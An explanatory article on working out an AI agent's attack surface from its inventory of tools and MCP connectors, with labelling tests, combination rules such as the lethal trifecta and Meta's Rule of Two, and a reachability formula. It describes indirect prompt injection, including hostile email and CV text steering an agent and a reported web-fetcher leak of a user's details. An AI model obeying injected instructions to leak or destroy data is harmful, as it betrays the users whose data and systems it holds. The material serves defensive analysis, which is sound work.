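# Deriving an AI agent's attack surface from its inventory of tools and connectors

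## Agents, connectors and the idea of an attack surface

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. Each tool is one function the model can call, such as "read file", "send email" or "run this command". An agent's inventory is the full list of its tools, with their settings and credentials. A system's attack surface is, roughly, everything an attacker could use to get into it or get something out of it.

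A defender can usually obtain an agent's inventory of tools before anything goes wrong, and the inventory is much easier to inspect than the behaviour of a language model. These are good reasons to try to derive from it which compromises the agent is open to. How well this works depends first of all on how the agent uses its tools.

### One request through an agent

A hypothetical agent has four tools: search the mailbox, read a message, create a calendar event, and send an email. A user asks it to find out when a shop will deliver some furniture and put the date in the calendar. The agent works through the same loop that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

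The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a definition of every tool. Each definition has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments. For "send an email", these would be a recipient, a subject and a body. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it first requests a mailbox search for the shop's name. The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt as text, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The same process repeats to retrieve one of the messages, which contains the date, and then to create a calendar event. The turn ends when the model tells the user that the delivery is in the calendar. According to Bolin, a turn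 can include hundreds of tool calls.

The prompt grows with each step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and earlier turns remain when the user writes again. Text that a tool returned at the third step is therefore still in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the conversation has passed a set length and Codex has condensed it. The list of tools also stays in the prompt. The delivery date gives the agent no reason to send an email, but the model could call the "send an email" tool at any step.

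### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

Bolin's sample list includes tools from three sources. Codex itself provides the shell, which runs commands on the user's machine. OpenAI's API provides web search, and a server that the user has added provides a weather forecast. Such a server is a connector, a packaged link to an outside service that gives the agent one or more tools. Codex runs its shell in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach. The sandbox does not cover tools from added servers, so those servers have to enforce their own limits.

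The common standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool. It coordinates the model, keeps the conversation, and handles the user's consent. The host creates a client for each service, and each client talks to exactly one server. The server offers the tools and can run on the user's machine or on the internet. The sample set-up in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) has one host with three clients, which connect it to separate servers for local files,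 a database and outside services.

The client requests the server's list of tools and gets back their names, descriptions and input schemas. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. For a weather tool, the argument is a city and the result is a few lines of text with the temperature. Results can also contain images, audio or structured data. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these exchanges, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself as the task seems to require. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also allows a server's list of tools to change over time, so an inventory can go out of date.

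MCP is designed to keep servers apart, so a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. This protects the connectors from one another, but it protects the user less, because the host gathers what all the servers return into a single context for a single model. Even though a mail server cannot query the database server, the model can query the database and then put the answer into an email.

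### Indirect prompt injection

In the furniture example, anyone who knows the email address can put text into the mailbox. Suppose a stranger sends a message that mentions the delivery and also asks the agent to forward some other correspondence. The search finds the message, the reading tool returns it, and the harness appends it to the prompt. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it can use the sending tool to carry it out. The stranger never logged in to anything, and both tools worked as their developers intended.

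This is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads while working. The concept goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), which demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat assistant, code-completion engines and purpose-built test applications. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can write a document that a model retrieves can put instructions in front of the model, and they compared processing untrusted documents to running arbitrary code.

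*LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares this fault to one in the telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Databases had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Developers now send the command and the user's data separately, so the database engine can never treat the data as a command.

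A language model has no such separation. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model takes in one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. If a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it in the text, the model receives both instructions in the same sequence.

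Developers label which parts of a prompt come from the user and which come from a tool, and they train models to give the user's words more authority. The labels help, but they don't guarantee that a model will treat text according to its source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) traces the problem to these systems' use of natural language for data, instructions, policies and plans all at once.

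It is still unclear how much the defences can improve. David C expects training, detection and clearer marking of data to make attacks harder, but doubts that they will ever eliminate the problem the way separating commands from data eliminated SQL injection. His post advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that a stranger can persuade to misuse its real powers. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, likewise requires designers to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

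That rule makes the inventory important. If the model may follow any instruction, its tools determine how much damage it can do. David C describes the worst case of an injection as whatever could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

### How software security measures an attack surface

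Software security had a formal measure of attack surface long before there were agents. It covers only the resources in a system that an attacker can use to cause damage. To find them, the analyst looks for entry points, where data come in from outside, and exit points, where data go out. These resources are of three kinds: methods, which are the program's functions that receive or send data; channels, such as network connections, through which an attacker reaches the program; and untrusted data items, such as files or database records that an attacker can write and the program later reads.

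These resources do not all count equally. Each one gets a weight, which is the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of getting to use it:

r(x) = damage potential of x / attacker's effort to use x

The attack surface is then a set of three sums, one over the methods m, one over the channels c and one over the untrusted data items d:

attack surface = ( Σ r(m), Σ r(c), Σ r(d) )

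For a method, the analyst estimates damage potential from the privileges it runs with, and effort from the access rights a caller needs. Suppose administrator privileges score 5 for damage potential and ordinary privileges 3, while open access scores 1 for effort and access behind a login 3. Dividing damage potential by effort, a method that runs as administrator and is open to everybody contributes 5/1 = 5 to the attack surface, and a method with ordinary privileges behind a login contributes 3/3 = 1. The scores reflect the analyst's own ranking of privileges and obstacles, so the totals are useful for comparing two versions of a program or two similar programs, but they are not probabilities. The metric also does not measure whether the code has bugs, so a program with a small attack surface may still have a fatal flaw.

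Much of this applies to agents. "Read a message" is an entry point and "send an email" is an exit point. A memory store, in which the agent keeps notes for later sessions, is an untrusted data item if outside text can get into it. A database tool with an administrator's password has more damage potential than one that can only read. The effort an attacker needs also varies, since posting a comment on a public web page is easier than getting a sentence into a company's internal wiki.

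The method runs into difficulty with agents because it treats the surface as the sum of separate contributions. This is reasonable when the program's code fixes which component calls which. In an ordinary web shop, the function that reads customers' reviews may have no connection to the function that sends invoices, and a reviewer can confirm this from the code. In an agent, the model chooses the order of calls at run time, after reading what the previous calls returned. Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group that studies agents, concludes that a defender has to consider every possible combination of the available tools.

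The number of combinations rises quickly with the number of tools. A set of n tools has 2ⁿ subsets, or 1,024 for ten tools and more than a million for twenty. Counting order and repetition, an agent with twenty tools can make five calls in 20⁵ ways, or 3.2 million. Order can matter because reading a secret and then sending an email may leak the secret, while the reverse order does not. Two tools with small weights can therefore be dangerous together, and adding up their individual weights does not account for this. The best-known example of a dangerous combination is software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which one agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out.

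The difference here between agents and ordinary software is one of degree. Programs with plug-ins or scripting also leave the order of some steps open until run time, and a developer can build an agent that must follow a fixed sequence. But much of an agent's usefulness comes from its freedom to combine tools in orders its developer didn't foresee.

### Impossible, possible and likely

One thing a defender can learn from an inventory is which attacks it rules out. If none of the tools can send anything beyond the user's own machine, an attacker should be unable to get data out through the agent, however the model interprets its instructions. This is the most valuable kind of conclusion because it does not depend on the model's judgement. It does depend on the list being complete and on each tool doing only what its description states, since a single overlooked way to send data out would make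 the conclusion false.

A compromise is reachable if the tools in the inventory together supply everything the attack needs. In the furniture example, the theft of correspondence is reachable because one tool brings in strangers' text and private messages and another sends mail. This finding follows from Dehghantanha's worst-case assumption about the model. It can overstate the risk, for instance if the host asks the user to approve every outgoing email and the user reads the requests carefully.

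Most owners of an agent would like to know which outcomes are likely, but an inventory contains little of the information needed to judge that. Likelihood depends on whether anybody wants the data, how easily hostile text can reach the agent, and how often the model follows injected instructions. If the owner replaces the model with one that resists injection better, the tools and reachable outcomes stay the same, but the share of attacks that succeed may fall substantially.

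## Listing the tools and labelling what each one allows

A defender has to establish what an agent can do before working out what an attacker could do through it. This step produces a table with one row per tool, listing the tool's name, the settings and credentials it works with, and up to six labels for what it allows.

### Where the list comes from

The defender can find the harness's own tools, such as Codex's shell, in the harness's settings. A configuration file on the user's computer usually lists the MCP server for each connector, with either the server's web address or the command that starts it.

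A scanner can collect much of this automatically. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, looks where thirteen well-known agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, keep their configuration files. It then connects to each server it finds and retrieves its tool descriptions. If the server runs on the user's own machine, the scanner has to start it with the command in the configuration file, and that command could be malicious. Agent Scan therefore prompts the user for consent before starting such a server, and Snyk advises users to scan unfamiliar configurations inside a sandbox. If the user declines, the scanner records the server but not its tools. Agent Scan also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis, which may be a problem for a company with confidential internal tools.

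The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so a defender who logs in as an administrator may see a different list from the agent's. Long lists arrive in several pages, and a scanner that reads only the first will miss tools. A public directory gives a preview of connectors that nobody has installed yet. Claude's directory had more than 950 servers in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

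Two agents with the same tools can have different access because their credentials differ. Many connectors use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service access to an account at another without sharing the password. The user grants this access in scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail" or "send mail". Claude requests the scopes that a connector advertises as required. Anthropic explains that if the connector advertises none, Claude falls back on the scopes published by the connector's authorisation server, which may be broader than the connector needs. The row should therefore record the scopes the user granted. Servers on the user's machine often have wide access without any such grant. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that they run under the user's identity and inherit the user's files and environment settings, where programs often keep passwords and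 keys.

### Six labels and their tests

Each label has a question, and the tool gets the label if the answer is yes.

- Reads untrusted content: could an outsider have written some of the text that the tool returns?
- Reads private data: can the tool return anything the owner would not want to publish?
- Sends data out: can text that the model chooses reach a place where an outsider could read it?
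- Changes state: can a call alter anything outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance?
- Runs code: can the model write a program or system command that the tool then executes?
- Stores text for later sessions: can text from this session come back into the prompt in a later one?

The tests for untrusted content, private data and sending data out follow closely matching definitions in two sources. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) is a large study of data theft through MCP servers, and Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* explains the warnings from the mcp-scan scanner. Invariant Labs also defines a "destructive" tool as one whose effects the owner cannot undo, such as deleting a file or sending money. Many changes are less serious, so it helps to note in the row whether the owner could reverse them.

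Untrusted content is the hardest label to judge. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the judgement into four parts. The first is how easily an attacker can write to the source, since anyone can publish a web page but a company's issue tracker requires an account. The second is whether the text reaches the model word for word or only as a summary or an extract. The third is whether the output has room for an instruction, as free text does, unlike a true-or-false value. The fourth is whether any filter removes instructions on the way. By this test, a tool that returns an account balance carries little risk, while one that passes on issue-tracker comments verbatim carries a lot.

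A tool's output schema, if it has one, helps show whether the output has room for an attacker's instructions. In one of the Model Context Protocol specification's examples, a weather tool returns temperature and humidity as numbers but conditions as text. An attacker who controlled the weather service could put an instruction in the text field. For now, filters seldom prevent this. Of 143 tools that Zhang and colleagues examined, 132 passed outside data to the model unsanitised.

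Zhang and colleagues count text on the user's own disk as the attacker's if it arrived in a downloaded code repository, an installed package or a cached web page. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which traces data through the code of MCP servers, likewise treats file contents, program output and logs as external content. An ordinary file reader therefore usually gets this label, although its name suggests it reads only the user's own documents.

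Code execution is easier to spot and has wider consequences, because a program can read files, contact the internet and save text. A tool that runs code may need most of the other labels too. Such tools are not rare. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and counted 687 tools on them that could run shell commands without access controls. Database tools are a borderline case. A tool whose queries can only read tables does not need the label, but some database systems let a query with enough privileges start programs on the machine.

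Answering six questions about every tool by hand is slow, so scanners use language models. Snyk's AI classifiers label tools as destructive, sensitive or public. *Parasites in the Toolchain* has a model consider all of a server's tools together. Zhang and colleagues' system uses only names, descriptions and input schemas, and costs an average of $1.65 per server. All of these methods inherit any mistakes in the descriptions, which may not match what the code does.

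In doubtful cases it is safer to apply the label and risk wasting some of the defender's time than to omit it and risk missing an attack. Zhang and colleagues deliberately do this, keeping any plausible route for hostile text until there is evidence against it.

### How settings change the labels

Two email tools can have the same name and description and still need different labels. If the model can fill in any recipient, the tool gets the label "sends data out". If the owner has fixed the recipients as three colleagues, the model still controls the text of the message but cannot send it directly to a stranger. That tool doesn't need the label unless one of the three addresses is a mailing list with outside members or forwards its mail elsewhere.

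A limit that restricts a tool to writing to colleagues should remove a label only if the server's code enforces it by rejecting every other address. That check does not depend on the model. If the limit is just a sentence in the tool's description, an injected instruction could lead the model to ignore it.

A tool's labels are not always obvious. For example, a tool that fetches web pages clearly reads untrusted content, but it can also send data out. To fetch a page, it sends the page's address to the website, and websites commonly log the addresses requested. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can try to get a model to request an address containing private information, then read that information in the log. The user may see nothing, since the request can happen in the background while an image loads.

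A tool limited to well-known sites can still end up on other sites, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors. OpenAI instead checks whether an independent index of the public web already contains the exact address. If it does, the address is unlikely to include a particular user's secrets, and the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to find another source or the user sees a warning.

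Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool* describes a fetcher that can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result, so the model cannot fetch an address it has made up. Developers can also set a list of allowed sites and a maximum number of requests. Anthropic still warns of "residual risk" and advises against using the tool where the model handles untrusted input and sensitive data together.

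Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude by exploiting its web fetcher's permission to follow links on pages it had already fetched. Anthropic has since removed that permission. This suggests that a restricted fetcher should keep the label "sends data out", with the restriction written beside it. The restriction makes a leak harder, but a single gap in the rule makes a leak possible again.

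### MCP's own annotations

MCP has its own labelling scheme, which the protocol's maintainers added in March 2025. A server's author can annotate each tool with a display title and four true-or-false hints. The definitions and defaults below come from the Model Context Protocol schema, and the last column gives the nearest of the six labels.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|
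| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Changes state (if false) |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes as well as additions | True | Changes state, perhaps irreversibly |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False | None |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an open world of outside entities | True | Reads untrusted content or sends data out |

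The defaults are cautious, so a client should assume that a tool without hints can make destructive changes and interact with the outside world. In a March blog post about the scheme, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that many servers ship without annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

Connector directories can push server authors to annotate their tools. Anthropic requires every tool in a connector submitted to Claude's directory to have a title and the applicable read-only or destructive hint, and it attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations. The requirement makes the hints more common, but the server's author still writes them.

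The main reason for caution is that a server can declare a tool read-only and still have it delete files. The current specification, dated July 28, 2026, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Under the Model Context Protocol schema, clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. One of the protocol's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients in practice treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it.

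Even accurate hints don't cover private data, code execution or text stored for later sessions. The open-world hint combines reading from outside with sending to the outside, which an analyst needs to keep separate. The schema gives a memory tool as an example of a closed world, yet a memory can contain text that the agent copied from a stranger's web page. The author of a URL fetcher can honestly mark it as read-only, and a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools will then let it send out data without asking the user.

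Five proposals for richer annotations were open in March 2026, including one on trust and sensitivity written by GitHub and OpenAI, and the working group on annotations later counted six. For now, a defender can use hints from a server the organisation runs as a first draft of the labels. Hints from an unknown server can reasonably add a label but should not remove one, since a dishonest author has little reason to make a tool look more dangerous than it is.

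### What the list leaves out

Some connectors are missing from the list because nobody registered them. A scanner that checks known locations will miss an agent that an employee wrote and configured in an unusual folder. A network scan will miss servers that run only on someone's laptop.

Public directories cannot fill these gaps. Padilla combined eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and internet-wide scans, and found that none adequately covered the population of servers on its own. The population also changes quickly. Of 464 servers Padilla confirmed in one round of measurements, 41.6% had disappeared about three days later. A defender is better off building a dated inventory from each agent's own configuration than starting from a public catalogue.

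Even a listed connector can be hard to inspect. Zhang and colleagues counted 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry. Of these, 3,007 (16%) offered a remote service but published neither a software package nor a link to source code. An outside analyst can examine such a server only by reading its descriptions and running whatever tests its operator allows.

Connectors can also pass data to other services that do not appear in the inventory. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged that 189 (39%) appeared to call a second AI service. In one of its examples, Zoom's meeting search tool looks read-only, but the user's query, including any sensitive details, may go to one of twelve companies that process data for Zoom's AI features.

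PromptArmor sells monitoring of this kind of risk, so it benefits from a striking figure. The share is also much smaller when counted by tool, at about 5% (386 of 7,517). The review flagged these tools as highly likely to call another AI service but did not confirm that each one does. Many of these calls are unsurprising, since 109 of the flagged tools generate images or other content. Still, the review shows a real limit of the inventory, which is that the agent's owner sees one connector and may not know which companies handle the data sent through it.

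When a connector passes data to another service, the data goes to a business that the connector's developer chose rather than to an attacker. The immediate concerns are where that business stores the data, how long it keeps the data and whether it trains models on it. The tool's row should name the service if the defender can identify it, but should be labelled "sends data out" only if an outsider could read what arrives there. Otherwise nearly every cloud service would get the label, and it would no longer help the defender find tools that an attacker could use to steal data.

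### A sample inventory

The table below applies the six tests to a hypothetical office assistant with six tools.

| Tool | Settings | Reads untrusted content | Reads private data | Sends data out | Changes state | Runs code | Stores text for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | User's documents and downloads | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Database query | Customer records, read-only login | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
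| Mailbox reader | User's whole mailbox | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Email sender | Any recipient | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| URL fetcher | Any address on the public web | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Memory | Saves notes and recalls them later | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are not obvious. The database contains untrusted content because customers wrote some of it, for instance in a complaint form. The email sender can store text for later because it can write to the user's own address, where the mailbox reader will find the message. The URL fetcher can change state because opening some links triggers an action, such as confirming a subscription. The memory returns private data because its notes describe the user, and it returns untrusted content if the agent has ever saved part of a web page or an email.

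No tool in the table runs code. If the list is complete and the labels are right, an attacker cannot use this assistant to run a program on the user's computer.

Small changes to the settings would alter the table. With an administrator's login, the database tool could change or delete customer records. With access to the company's internal network, the URL fetcher could read private pages. If the owner allowed the email sender to send only to a few colleagues, and not to the user's own address, the email sender would lose its labels for sending data out and storing text. The assistant could still send data out through the URL fetcher.

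## Working out which combinations of tools are dangerous

The labels in the sample inventory describe one tool at a time. To predict compromises from them, a defender also needs rules for which labels are dangerous together. Security researchers wrote such rules for phone apps long before agents had tools.

### Kirin's rules for Android apps

An Android app declares the permissions it wants in a manifest, a file packaged with the app. *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009) presented Kirin, a security service that checked the manifest against nine rules when a user installed an app. Kirin did not analyse the app's code. One rule banned a permission outright, and the other eight banned combinations.

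| An app must not have | What it could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Permission to set the debugged app | Turn on debugging for another app |
| Phone state, audio recording and internet | Record incoming calls and upload them |
| Outgoing-call processing, audio recording and internet | Record outgoing calls and upload them |
| Precise location, internet and starting at boot | Track the user continuously |
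| Approximate location, internet and starting at boot | Track the user continuously, less precisely |
| Receiving and writing text messages | Hide or alter incoming messages |
| Sending and writing text messages | Send messages and hide the evidence |
| Installing and removing shortcuts | Swap a shortcut for one to a fake app |
| Setting preferred apps and receiving call requests | Take over from the phone's dialler |

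Many legitimate apps need the microphone, and many need internet access. An app that has both and can also detect when a call begins could eavesdrop on the call, though Kirin could not determine whether it would.

Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel ran the rules on 311 of the most popular apps in the official Android Market, and ten (about 3%) failed. Five of these had functions dangerous enough that users should install them only with extreme caution. The other five seemed to need their permissions to do what their descriptions promised.

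Kirin checked each app separately, but an agent's defender has to check all the connectors together, because the model can use any of their tools in the same conversation.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known rule for agents concerns the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three. These can come from different vendors, none of whom sees the whole combination. When researchers found such thefts in commercial assistants, the vendors usually closed the route by which the data left. Users who combine tools from several sources have no vendor to do this for them, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

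The trifecta only covers data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. Sabotage requires fewer capabilities. If an agent reads strangers' email and can delete calendar entries, a hostile message could lead it to wipe the calendar without retrieving anything secret or sending anything out. Invariant Labs therefore gives its scanner a three-component rule for data leaks and a two-component rule for destructive actions.

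In October 2025, Meta proposed a rule that covers both kinds of harm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) defines three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta modelled the rule on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The Chromium guideline dates from 2019 and lets code combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*, quoted in Willison, 2025).

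Meta's example is an email assistant that has all three properties because it reads incoming mail (A), searches the user's inbox (B) and sends replies (C). Its developer can remove A by letting it process mail only from trusted senders. Running it in a test environment without real data would remove B. To remove C, the developer can restrict replies to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. The user loses something different with each option, and the rule lets the developer choose among them.

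Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram originally marked every pair of properties as "safe", including A with C. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

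Under Ayzenberg's reading, a tool that can cancel the user's real bookings has both B and C, so adding a single source of untrusted text gives the agent all three properties. The Rule of Two then gives the same answer as Invariant Labs' two-component rule for sabotage. However, the wording could still lead a developer to take B to mean only private data and approve an agent that should fail.

### A formal rule for reachable outcomes

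All these rules have the same logical form. Let ℓ(t) be the set of labels on tool t. The label union of an inventory T is every label that appears on at least one of its tools:

L(T) = ⋃ ℓ(t), over all tools t in T

Let R(o) be the set of labels that an attacker needs for outcome o. Then:

o is reachable if R(o) ⊆ L(T)

A new connector c, treated as the set of tools it brings, opens o if the outcome was unreachable before and is reachable afterwards:

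R(o) ⊄ L(T) and R(o) ⊆ L(T ∪ c)

The six labels are enough to define four broad outcomes. The table compares how the trifecta and the Rule of Two treat each one.

| Outcome | Labels needed | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | Reads untrusted content, reads private data, sends data out | Covers it | Covers it |
| Sabotage | Reads untrusted content, changes state | Does not cover it | Covers it if the system is sensitive |
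| Running an attacker's code | Reads untrusted content, runs code | Does not cover it | Covers it if the code can reach anything sensitive |
| Planting instructions for later | Reads untrusted content, stores text for later sessions | Does not cover it | Covers it only if the developer counts stored text as untrustworthy |

The last row is a weak point of any rule that applies to one session at a time, because a memory tool can bring old text into a new session's otherwise fresh context.

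Every row includes untrusted content because the table covers indirect prompt injection. An agent that reads only trusted text can still delete the wrong file. Meta warns that satisfying its rule does not protect against an agent's own errors or excessive privileges.

### Why the check is quick

A defender can find out whether any combination of tools has all the labels for an outcome by checking the full inventory once. Adding a tool to a set can add labels but never removes any, so if a subset has all the labels, the full inventory has them too. This avoids checking every subset, the number of which doubles with each new tool.

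A program can store each tool's labels as six bits, one per label. For 20 tools, it takes the union of the 20 entries and compares the result with the four outcomes. When the owner adds a connector, the program only has to add the new labels to the stored union and compare again.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, built a check like this for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. The checker uses eight labels and ten forbidden combinations. It blocks the installation of a new skill that completes a combination the researchers class as critical, and warns about less severe combinations. It can also identify the installed skill that supplied the other half of a dangerous pair. With 1,520 skills, the whole process took less than a millisecond per installation.

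A label can also imply other labels. A tool that runs code can often read files and contact the internet, so a defender might add a rule that "runs code" implies "reads private data" and "sends data out". *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a general method for applying such rules. A program starts with the agent's abilities, applies every rule whose conditions they satisfy, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the rule set. The method requires a fixed list of abilities and rules. In access-control systems where programs can create and pass on rights without limit, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program could gain a particular right.

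Spera also proves that two sets of abilities can each be safe alone but unsafe when combined. In the smallest example, two abilities together produce a forbidden third. An agent that can only read files cannot leak a document, and one that can only send email never reads hostile text that it might obey, but an agent with both abilities can leak the document. Approving each connector separately therefore does not guarantee that the whole inventory is safe. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a related criticism of the 2025 list of top ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security organisation. The list describes risks in separate components and does not address attacks that chain several tools.

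Every subset of a safe set is safe, so removing a tool never makes a new outcome possible. A defender can also reduce an unsafe set to a minimal one, which becomes safe if any one tool is removed. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimal is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast solution. This appears to be a mistake, because Spera's own definition only requires running the method once on the whole set and once with each member left out, which is fast. Listing every minimal unsafe set is harder because their number can grow exponentially.

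### Adding connectors one at a time

The table below applies the rule to the office assistant from the sample inventory. The assistant starts with a file reader and a database query tool, and its owner then adds the other tools one by one.

| Tool added | Labels new to the union | Outcomes opened |
|---|---|---|
| File reader and database query (start) | Reads untrusted content, reads private data | None |
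| Mailbox reader | None | None |
| URL fetcher | Sends data out, changes state | Theft of data, sabotage |
| Email sender | Stores text for later sessions | Planting instructions for later |
| Memory | None | None |
| Second email sender | None | None |

At the start, a customer can put hostile text into a complaint form and perhaps get the assistant to give its user a false answer, but cannot use the assistant to achieve any of the four outcomes.

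The URL fetcher completes the trifecta even without the email sender. The file reader and the database already supplied private data and untrusted content, and the fetcher adds a way to send data out. An owner could easily overlook this, since people usually install a fetcher to read web pages rather than to send anything.

The first email sender makes one more outcome possible because it is labeled as able to store text. It might not need that label without the mailbox reader, which can retrieve mail sent to the user's own address. A defender who adds a connector should therefore check whether it changes the labels on tools already in the inventory.

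A second email sender with the same settings has the same labels as the first, so adding it makes no new outcomes possible. Adding the mailbox reader doesn't either, but it puts the user's correspondence at risk and gives strangers a much easier way to reach the model than a complaint form. The calculation identifies the connector that completes a dangerous set, so its result depends on the order of installation. If the owner had installed the email sender before the fetcher, adding the sender would have made all three outcomes possible, and adding the fetcher would have made no new ones possible.

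For the same reason, removing the connector that opened an outcome does not necessarily close it again. Once the assistant has all six original tools, removing the fetcher leaves theft reachable through the email sender. To close an outcome, the owner has to remove every tool that supplies one of the labels it needs. For theft, the choice is as follows:

- Five tools read untrusted content.
- Four tools read private data.
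- Two tools send data out.

Removing or restricting the two exits is the smallest change and the vendors' usual fix. The assistant would still have the memory tool, though, so an attacker could corrupt the user's notes or plant instructions in them.

### What toxic flow analysis adds

The label union gives a yes or no for each outcome, so an agent that might leak one address gets the same result as one that might leak a whole customer database. In July 2025, Invariant Labs introduced toxic flow analysis, which traces the routes an attack could take. A toxic flow is a sequence of individually legitimate tool calls that together cause a security violation.

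The analysis first builds a graph of the possible sequences of tool calls. For each tool, it records how far the content can be trusted, how sensitive the data is, and whether an attacker could use the tool to send data out. It then finds the sequences that would lead to a violation and scores them. The graph can draw on tool descriptions, settings, and records of what the agent does in use.

In the sample assistant, five tools can supply hostile text, four can supply private data, and two can send data out. This gives 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 combinations that could be used to steal data. Some use the same tool twice, and Invariant Labs notes that a single tool may play all three roles. Snyk points out that an attacker could plant text in a public code contribution instead of a support ticket, or take secrets from a database instead of a file. Blocking one route therefore does little if the others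 remain open.

If the agent can call any tool after any other, the graph and the label union show the same reachable outcomes, because whenever all the necessary labels are present, some sequence uses them in the right order. They differ only if something outside the model rules out certain sequences.

Meta describes an agent that starts with internet access and no access to sensitive systems. Before the agent opens any internal system, the host disables its outside communication for the rest of the session. A check that combines the agent's properties over the whole session would flag it for data theft, because at some point it has had all three: untrusted input, sensitive access and outside communication. However, the graph contains no route from the internal data to an outside channel. Hostile text from the internet is still in the context and could lead to sabotage if the agent can change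 the internal systems.

The graph can also account for what kind of data each route can carry. An email body can hold an entire document, while a booking tool that accepts only a date can carry very little. If the server enforces that limit, the route from customer records to the booking tool is much less useful to a thief. Microsoft describes an approach called information-flow control, which labels each piece of data with how far to trust it and who may read it. This is more precise than labeling the tool, because a tool's label has to cover the worst thing the tool might return, not just what it returned this time.

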